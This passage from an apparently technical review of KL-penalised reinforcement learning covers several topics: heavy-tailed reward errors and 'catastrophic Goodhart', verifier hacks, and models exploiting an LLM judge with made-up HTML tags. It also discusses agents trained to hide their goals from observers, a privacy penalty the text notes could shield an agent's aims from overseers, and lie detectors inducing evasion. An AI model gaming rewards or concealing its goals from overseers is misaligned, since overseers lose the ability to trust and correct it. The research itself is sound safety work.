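Once the KL budget exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing it can't help, because the data don't contain enough information to use it. For 300,000 comparisons, the upper and lower bounds put this point between about 7 and 13 nats per response, if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. Doubling the data raises the upper bound by only 0.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

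### Heavy-tailed errors

The bell curve in that model matters because a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where they write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every k > 0 as t grows. Financial returns are an example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and still have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

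To prove this, Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these scores exceeds t, so together they add at least about c to the average. For large t, the divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(score > t) ),

where P is the probability under the reference. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero.

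Suppose a bug in the shop's scoring system inflates some satisfaction scores. A fraction 1/t³ of the clerks' emails score above t, for any t ≥ 1. The agent writes as the clerks do, except that it raises the probability of scoring above t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Clerks exceed it | Agent exceeds it | Gain in average score | KL(agent‖reference), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
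| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.0024 |

An agent that scored above a billion in one email out of a million would gain 1,500 points for about 0.00005 nats.

If the scores have a light tail, with a fraction e^(−t) of emails scoring above t, then raising that fraction to 10/t adds about 10 points to the average score and requires nearly 10 nats of KL divergence at each of these thresholds. No policy can gain 10 points with less than 7.6 nats.

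The difference follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Since the penalised objective can never exceed β · ln Z,

expected reward ≤ β · ( KL + ln Z ),

where Z is the average of exp(R/β) under the reference. If the reward is light-tailed, Z is finite for a large enough β, so a limit on KL also limits the reward. With a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the inequality gives no limit and the penalised objective has no best policy.

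"Catastrophic Goodhart" is Kwa and colleagues' name for gaining enormous proxy reward with no more true utility than the reference policy. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Catastrophic Goodhart isn't necessarily a disaster. In the last row of the table, the agent behaves like the clerks in 99.99% of its emails, and the owner would have to read about 10,000 of them to find one that exploits the bug. A small KL keeps the average harm close to the clerks' if the harm an email can do is light-tailed, but if it is heavy-tailed, the average harm can be as large as the proxy reward in the example.

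Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if the reward error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is unbounded. The optimal agent still selects partly for error. In a similar calculation by Gao and colleagues, where true reward and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

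### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The distributions of Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chat model's text looked roughly like bell curves. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

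Random samples rarely include extreme rewards, so the experiment also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model.

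These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, though they can behave like heavy-tailed rewards over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues also note that their low-KL policies are only one way to score well, and that training might not find them.

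If reward models have light tails, Gao and colleagues' falling curves need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that the errors depend on true utility. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of utility, but its errors occur only for responses within one standard deviation of average utility. The highest scores then go almost entirely to these responses, so however hard an agent selects for score, the utility it gets is at most about one standard deviation above average. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

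Future rewards could have heavier tails. Developers can prevent this problem by capping the reward, but a cap can create its own errors. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward for profits has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign, to make its tails heavier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on this reward and used a stronger reward model to measure true reward. True reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

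In the shop, the three policies in the table would have order-2 divergences of 9.2, 11.5 and 16.1 nats, so aiming for rarer scores would increase the divergence instead of reducing it. The optimal policy also changes. Under an order-2 budget, its probability ratios grow in proportion to how far a score exceeds some threshold, whereas under KL they grow exponentially with the score.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that open reward models usually look light-tailed, so their experiment shows what would happen under heavy tails but gives little evidence of how common heavy tails are. They also used the same β for every order, which made the penalty stronger at higher orders and may explain some of the improvement.

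### The amount of change and its direction

Extreme scores can't occur when every reward is either 0 or 1. Developers often use such rewards for mathematics and programming, where a program called a verifier compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study verifiers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

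Suppose the shop replaces its satisfaction score with a checker that passes 40% of the clerks' emails. If the agent does at least as well on the penalised objective as the clerks, then

KL(agent‖reference) ≤ (rise in pass rate) / β,

since otherwise the penalty would cancel the extra reward. The pass rate can rise by at most 0.6. At β = 10, the divergence is therefore at most 0.06 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of a hack can change by at most 17 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the limit is 6 nats and Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing.

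The bound applies equally to increases and decreases in hacking. Suppose two emails both pass the checker, but the first resolves the customer's complaint and the second only appears to. If the second were the correct reply and the first the hack, the checker's verdicts would be the same, so training on those verdicts alone would make the same updates. An update that made the hack rarer in the original case would therefore make the correct reply rarer in the swapped case. Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying on the checker alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, even with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference.

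Pulling an agent back towards its reference policy can make hacks more common. If the agent has learned to prefer the helpful email more strongly than the clerks did, restoring the clerks' odds makes it choose the hack more often. Moya and colleagues show this with a closely related penalty on the odds between two responses.

Any useful guidance must therefore come from the reference policy or from further information about which answers are correct. The optimal KL-penalised policy keeps the relative probabilities that the reference policy gives to accepted answers. If the clerks' emails are 30% correct, 10% hacks and 60% failures, a very weak penalty leads to 75% correct emails and 25% hacks. Hacks are still a quarter of accepted emails, but the agent sends them two and a half times as often as the clerks did.

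Moya and colleagues' own remedy is auditing. They had a small language model replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture that included 30% hacks, so it didn't have to discover the flaw. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to correct the training updates, accuracy reached 97.2%. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%.

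The size of a KL penalty alone can deter some shortcuts. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that if a shortcut departs from the reference policy by some minimum amount at a fixed share of tokens, its penalty grows in proportion to the length of the response. Pages of corrupted reasoning therefore incur a large penalty, while a wrong final answer of a few tokens incurs only a small one. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment avoided this kind of penalty because, after a few empty replies, the reference policy itself predicted more empty replies.

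### When errors spread between prompts

Real training doesn't necessarily keep hacks at the same share of accepted answers as under the reference policy, because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this effect in a network with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single-digit numbers. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one.

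Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were hacks. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training but varied widely between runs. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

The pattern arises because an update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one problem also tends to make it more likely on others. If the verifier rejects the answer on those problems, training on them lowers its probability again, but this correction is absent when the verifier accepts the answer on every problem. The pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network.

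In the runs where each problem had its own wrong answer, a KL penalty with β = 0.3 raised hacks back to their original share and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The same pull towards the reference would help where training amplifies hacks. A penalty therefore helps only if the reference's mixture of right and wrong answers is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

The number of errors in a verifier poorly predicted the damage they did. At the higher learning rate, fixing the shared error left accuracy 38 points higher than fixing an equal number of scattered ones. Li and colleagues used a tiny network and planted the errors in advance, and the direction of the effect depended partly on the learning rate, so the size of the effect in a full language model is unknown.

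### Resets and gradient regularisation

Some alternatives to the KL penalty try to keep the proxy reward accurate without holding the agent near a reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change such as odd formatting produces a much higher score. Their method penalises the squared size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the expected reward changes with the model's parameters. Training then favours flatter regions, where they expect the proxy to be more accurate. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a smoothly varying true reward, so it doesn't directly cover language models.

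Ackermann and colleagues first studied reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current policy. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. No value of β closed the gap, even though resets lead in theory to the same optimal policy as a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty. Resets helped two of the other three models by 8 and 16 percentage points and made almost no difference to the third. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets lets the model settle in a flat region.

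They then compared the methods on general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano to judge how often each model's response beat a reference response.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
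| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty did better here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Every run also used early stopping, so the penalty added a benefit beyond that of early stopping. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reported a result closer to Gao and colleagues'. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter judge supplying the reward, using penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a much stronger judge showed a similar degree of reward hacking at every weight.

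Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three columns of the table, but it can also push a policy towards reward errors. Hacks became more common under it in Moya and colleagues' simulated test, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour regions where the proxy reward is flat and wrong.

### When developers keep the penalty

The KL penalty remains standard in RLHF, but developers differ on whether to use it for tasks with checkable answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. Developers who want a compromise can use a small β or reset the reference policy.

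The usual reason for dropping the KL penalty is that it slows learning. Another is that a rule that compares a final answer with the known solution is harder to fool than a reward model. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), on teaching models to choose between styles of reasoning, reports that removing the penalty raised average scores by 2.4 points for one model and 1.9 for another, and attributes the gains to freer exploration.

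Ackermann and colleagues trained two models on the same school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward, and their results show how much the choice depends on the reward. One reward came from fixed rules, and the other from a small language model acting as a judge with access to the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rules, 0.5 billion | Rules, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
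|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With fixed rules, the smaller model did 8 points worse with the KL penalty, and the larger model did about the same with or without it. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without the penalty. Models trained without the penalty learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give them undeservedly high scores.

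Training against a fixed rule can also go wrong. In another of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, an unpenalised model's accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after the first 250 training steps, even though the rule accepted only correct answers. With gradient regularisation, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Verifiers for programming are easier to exploit, since code can pass the available tests and fail on other inputs. So having a checkable task is not enough reason to drop the penalty.

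### Preserving skills and stability

Some developers keep the penalty for reasons unrelated to reward errors. A model that moves far from the reference policy to learn one task may lose skills it already had. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much performance fell on old ones, with an R² of 0.96.

This supports keeping the divergence small more than it supports an explicit penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(reference‖agent), which rises much more when the agent drops a behaviour than the usually penalised KL(agent‖reference) does. Reinforcement learning also tends to preserve skills without any penalty, because the model learns from its own outputs and tends to find a policy that solves the new task while staying close to where it started. In one test that Lambert describes, Chu and colleagues trained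 models to navigate using one way of giving directions and tested them on another. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the second from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on worked examples reduced it to 1.3%.

Developers can also protect skills more directly. When the performance of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, fell on public language tests, its developers kept the KL penalty and added an objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

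The stability argument for a KL penalty is more practical, because a penalty gives developers some protection before they know whether their reward is sound. Without one, the judge-trained model fell to 1.9% accuracy. Gradient regularisation protected the same model better, so a KL penalty isn't the only way to get this benefit.

### What would settle the question

Gao and colleagues' results disagree with Ackermann and colleagues'. An experiment could resolve the disagreement by comparing penalised and unpenalised agents at the same KL divergence, with the same reward model, several random seeds and equally careful tuning. If true reward depended only on divergence, the penalty would be a form of early stopping. If penalised agents did better at the same divergence, the penalty would also be improving the direction of training. Developers would need to repeat the comparison for reward models,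 judges and verifiers, because results so far differ between them.

A test for heavy tails would have to measure the reward's errors, not only its scores. Random sampling can't do this well, because a sample of 30,000 responses from the reference would almost certainly miss an error that occurs in one response in a billion. Yet an agent could exploit that error in 1% of its responses while diverging from the reference by 0.15 nats. Developers would need to search for responses with very high proxy rewards, have people judge them, and calculate how likely the reference is to produce them. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalised learning with a somewhat inaccurate model of the reward, but only for light-tailed noise, and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

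Researchers could repeat Li and colleagues' verifier experiment on a full-sized language model, using audits to identify the hacks. They would vary β and record how often hacks occur and what share of accepted answers are hacks. Li and colleagues suggest first measuring, for each wrong answer, how much of the model's tendency to give it falls on prompts where the verifier accepts it. If that measurement predicted which errors grow, developers could tell before training whether pulling the model towards the reference policy would reduce hacking or preserve it.

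## Whether closeness to a population helps or hinders observers

People can easily predict and work with an agent that acts like the rest of a population, and they can infer little from its actions about the person it serves. Researchers who build cooperative or private agents want this closeness. People who supervise agents have reason to worry about it because, for the same reason, they can infer little about the agent's goals.

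When the penalty measures an agent's divergence from its own average policy over goals, the expected penalty equals the mutual information between one action and the goal. Reducing the expected penalty therefore reduces what an overseer can learn about the goal from one action, on average, by the same amount.

Uniformity can also help an overseer, because outsiders stand out more. If a penalty has brought the other agents' refund rates to 1%, the shop's owner needs about a fifth as many emails to detect an agent with a 2% rate as she would if the others' rates ranged from 0.5% to 1.5%. But this doesn't help her detect an agent that trained under the same penalty and has moved close to 1%.

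### Sharing and hiding a goal

Strouse and colleagues tested how such a penalty affects an observer, using two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice knows which of two goals earns a reward, and Bob has to work it out by watching her. Alice trained alone, without any model of Bob. The researchers penalised her for diverging from her average policy to make her hide the goal, and rewarded the same divergence to make her reveal it.

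The first game takes place on a five-by-five grid with a goal in each of the top corners. Reaching the correct corner earns 1 point and reaching the other loses 1. When Alice trained to share the goal, she usually moved sideways towards the correct corner at once. When she trained to hide it, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning. Both routes take six moves from the middle of the bottom row, but the sideways route reveals the goal on the first move and the upward route reveals it on the fifth.

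Alice lost nothing by hiding her goal in this game. Hiding it only delayed its discovery, because anyone who sees where she finishes knows the goal. Her complete path always gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about it. An overseer who reviews finished episodes can therefore still identify the goal, but one who wants to stop Alice before she arrives has one move left in which to act instead of five.

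Strouse and colleagues then fixed Alice's policy and trained Bob to use what he saw. They trained five Alices of each kind and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported results for the best Bob. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it. The hiding Alice also beat him to the goal more often, by a similar margin. When Alice had no incentive either way, the results fell in between but closer to those for sharing. Bob's performance varied a lot between runs when Alice hid the goal, but hardly at all when she shared it.

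In the second game, Alice has to take a longer route to hide which door is correct. Each agent needs a key to open that door and can pick up only one key per episode. Alice can take a key that fits one door, or make a detour to a master key that opens both. Bob starts closer to the doors, so he gets there first if Alice reveals the correct one early. Without a penalty on information, Alice always took the short route, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every episode. With the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the initialisations. Bob then beat or tied with her in much less than half of the episodes.

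The penalty can lead an agent to give up reward to keep its goal hidden, even if it has never met an opponent, although here it did so only about half the time. Developers might produce this effect unintentionally. Strouse and colleagues note that Teh and colleagues had proposed a similar penalty, which also encourages hiding the goal, to help an agent apply what it learns about one goal to others. Strouse and colleagues suggest that hiding goals and transferring learning between them may be linked, but did not test this.

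### Game players anchored to people

Agents that learn by playing against copies of themselves can develop habits that human partners don't understand. In 2021 and 2022, Meta and its collaborators dealt with this by penalising game-playing agents for diverging from a model of human play.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, began with networks that imitate human moves in chess and Go. They added a look-ahead search that shifts probability towards better moves, with a KL term that keeps the resulting policy close to the imitation network's. When the KL term had a suitable strength, the search made the agents both stronger and more human-like. In chess, the model's accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, its accuracy at predicting professionals' moves rose from 57.8%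 to 58.5%. The agents could also win more than 85% of their games against the imitation networks. When the KL term was too weak, accuracy in chess fell to 52.4%, below that of imitation alone. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the chess and Go agents against people.

They also tried Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support. In the version they used, players can't exchange messages and have to signal through their moves. With a strong anchor (a penalty of 0.1 per nat), the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a penalty of 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% on score and 6% on prediction. Staying slightly close to human play therefore improved the agent's play, probably because its opponents also played somewhat like people.

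Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained two agents named Diplodocus with the same penalty. They entered these and two other agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. An equal split among the seven players would give each 14.3% of the score.

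| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger anchor to people | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | To beat a model of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are about 4 percentage points, so the gap between BRBot and the Diplodocus agents could be chance. DORA's low score is better evidence that compatibility with people matters, because an earlier study found DORA superhuman in a two-player version of the game.

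Three expert players then judged games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Two picked Diplodocus-High as the most human-like and the third picked Diplodocus-Low. One expert called Diplodocus-High "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". The same expert wanted to cooperate with Diplodocus-Low, partly because its reasons for changing alliances were predictable, but added that an opponent might exploit this. The experts compared the agents with one another, so their verdicts don't show whether they could have told an agent from a person.

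Cicero, a later agent, played the full game, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's average score over 40 online games was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Cicero combined a language model with planning, and a KL penalty kept its self-play training close to human behaviour. The website told users that the site took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these particular games included an AI.

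Cicero sent 5,277 messages, and no player sent a message during a game suggesting they had noticed it was a bot. One player mentioned afterwards that an account might be a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed because players had only five minutes per turn and people make similar mistakes. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes a later study that attributed Cicero's wins more to its strategy than to its communication.

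It isn't clear how much the anchor helped Cicero pass as human, because its language model had also learned from almost 13 million human messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that in earlier games without messages, some players tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, but often failed. Moves alone may therefore reveal little about who is playing, whether or not the agent has an anchor.

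### The two-world test

Privacy is the clearest case in which people want an observer to learn less. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that shop or send messages for a user. In one task, the user wants cheap gardening gloves and has also told the agent that his pension fund has collapsed and his daughter is addicted to opioids. The shop needs to know only about the gloves.

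To measure what leaks, He and colleagues create a twin of each task, with the same request but different private details. In this task's twin, the user has a small side business and a daughter with migraines. The agent runs in one of the two worlds, chosen at random. An observer sees everything that reaches the shop, including messages, searches, products viewed and the basket, and guesses which world it came from. The observer's advantage is twice its success rate minus 1, ignoring the sign, so it is 0% for random guesses and 100% for perfect ones.

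The best possible observer guesses correctly with probability

(1 + TV) / 2, where TV ≤ √( J / 2 ).

TV is the total variation distance between what the shop sees in the two worlds, and J is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. J is also the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the true world. If developers subtract this ratio from the agent's reward, they limit how well any observer with the shop's view can tell the two worlds apart, whatever method it uses. The penalty is closely related to one that Strouse and colleagues used. Because KL is convex, the average divergence of the two worlds' distributions from their mean is at most J/2, and so is the information about which world is real.

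The exact ratio is too hard to calculate, so He and colleagues estimate it with a frozen copy of the agent's original model. Given what the shop saw, this copy produces odds for the two sets of private details. They average over both orders of presentation to remove any bias towards the first option, then subtract the odds the copy produces without that information. They use no KL penalty towards the original model, so the agent can move far from it as long as it acts the same way in both worlds.

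The table gives results for a version of the shopping task in which the agent has to talk to the shop's assistant to find a suitable product. The assistant also asks about the customer's circumstances. The observers are two larger language models that took no part in training.

| Method | Task success | Advantage, 32-billion-parameter observer | Advantage, 120-billion-parameter observer |
|---|---|---|---|
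| No protection | 58.6% | 80.9% | 53.9% |
| Training on task success only | 87.7% | 91.0% | 57.0% |
| Penalty on leaks in search queries | 91.2% | 86.3% | 60.0% |
| Penalty on mentions of private details | 90.2% | 50.8% | 38.5% |
| Removing unneeded details from the input | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Two-world penalty | 83.8% | 3.1% | 4.1% |

An advantage of 80.9% means the observer guessed correctly about 90% of the time, and 3.1% means about 52%. Training on task success alone increased the leakage. The two-world penalty nearly eliminated it. Task success with this penalty was well above the untrained agent's, but 7 points below that of the agent with a penalty on search queries.

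The two-world penalty was less effective in the messaging task. It reduced the 32-billion-parameter observer's advantage from 59.1% to 19.4%, and the helpfulness of the messages fell from 2.75 to 2.60 on a three-point scale.

A penalty on one channel doesn't discourage leaks through others, because it gives the same reward to agents that differ only in what they reveal through those other channels. Suppose an agent can look at either product A or product B without affecting its task. One agent always looks at A, while another looks at A if the user is ill and B if the user is well. Their search queries are identical, so a penalty on queries is the same for both. But a shop that records page views can tell from the second agent's choice of product whether the user is ill, which it can't do with the first agent.

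In the experiment, the queries revealed nothing, so the penalty on them applied in only 2.8% of training episodes. Meanwhile, the agent told the shop's assistant about the user's troubles. The penalty on mentions covered these messages but missed vague wording. After one user described a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the shop that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

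He and colleagues also trained an observer on records of each agent's behaviour. Its advantage was 86.3% against the unprotected agent and 0.2% against the agent with the two-world penalty. Combining eight shopping sessions raised an observer's advantage from 4.5% to 9.4%, less than the square-root growth the theory allows. A judge model found no sign that the agent had kept the penalty low by inventing a cover story.

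The shops are simulated, the question is scripted, and each method had only one training run. Any measured advantage is a lower limit on what a better observer could achieve.

The penalty applies only to observers who aren't entitled to the private details, so the user and developer can still see the full record. The theorem holds whatever the hidden fact is, so it would also hold if the fact were an agent's own aim and the observer were its overseer. Whether the method protects privacy or weakens oversight therefore depends on whom the developers choose to hide the fact from.

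### Observers with more than actions

A developer who has both the agent and the reference policy doesn't need to wait for actions, because she can read their probabilities directly.

For example, an outside observer needs about 4,900 emails to detect the shop's agent at β = 10. A developer with both models can immediately calculate that the log ratio is 0.287 for a refund and −0.013 for a standard reply. If training reached the optimal policy, she can multiply the gap of 0.3 by β to find that the reward for a refund was 3 higher than for a standard reply. She can do this however closely the agent resembles the clerks.

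She can also run the two-world test herself. If she suspects the agent favours a friend, she can give it the same complaint under the friend's name and under a stranger's, and compare the probabilities of a refund. A customer can't, because each customer sees only one version.

When the whole population has the same fault, observers can't find it by comparing the agents' actions. Training records help because the fault could still show in the reward the agents were trained on.

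Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied an observer that reads a model's internal activations to detect lies. The detector flags suspicious answers for careful review by simulated labellers, and a language model then trains on their ratings. Honest models were most likely when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, the model learned from existing pairs of answers instead of exploring its own, and a strong KL penalty kept it near an honest reference. Cundy and Gleave also recommend checking the result with a separate monitor that is kept out of training.

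When the detector caught 68% of lies, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as the weight of the KL penalty, β, rose. β made much less difference when the detector caught 91%, but reaching that rate meant accepting false alarms on 1% of honest answers instead of 0.1%.

These experiments used a single dataset and models already trained in honesty. Cundy and Gleave doubt whether such strong penalties are practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models are using smaller and smaller values of β. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) continues this work by mapping where honesty emerges in training with verifiable rewards.

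Closeness helped the overseer in this case because the reference was honest, so the penalty discouraged the behaviour she was worried about. In Strouse and colleagues' games, the reference was an average over all of Alice's goals, and her deviations from it were the only clue to her goal. An overseer should therefore want agents to stay close to a policy she trusts, but has reason to object if they stay close to an average that includes goals she wants to detect.

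### What would settle the question

An experiment could measure the benefits and costs of closeness in the same agents. Developers would give a group of agents known goals, one of them harmful, and train them in three ways: without a penalty, with a KL penalty towards an honest reference, and with a penalty towards the average policy over their goals. People would work with the agents on shared tasks while overseers tried to identify the harmful one. Some overseers would see only the first half of each episode, some would see all of it, and others could also query the models and read their activations.

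If the penalty that pulls agents towards the average hindered only overseers who saw just the agents' actions, developers could keep its benefits by giving overseers access to the models. If it also hindered overseers with full access, the conflict between compatibility and oversight would be much harder to avoid. Developers should also record how much reward each agent gives up, since an agent that takes a detour like Alice's may be giving up reward to hide its goal.

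A simpler test would show whether human anchors make agents harder to recognise. After each game of Diplomacy, players would guess which of their six opponents was the AI. Random guesses would be right one time in six. The test would need to compare anchored and unanchored agents of similar strength, because unusually good or bad play could reveal an agent.
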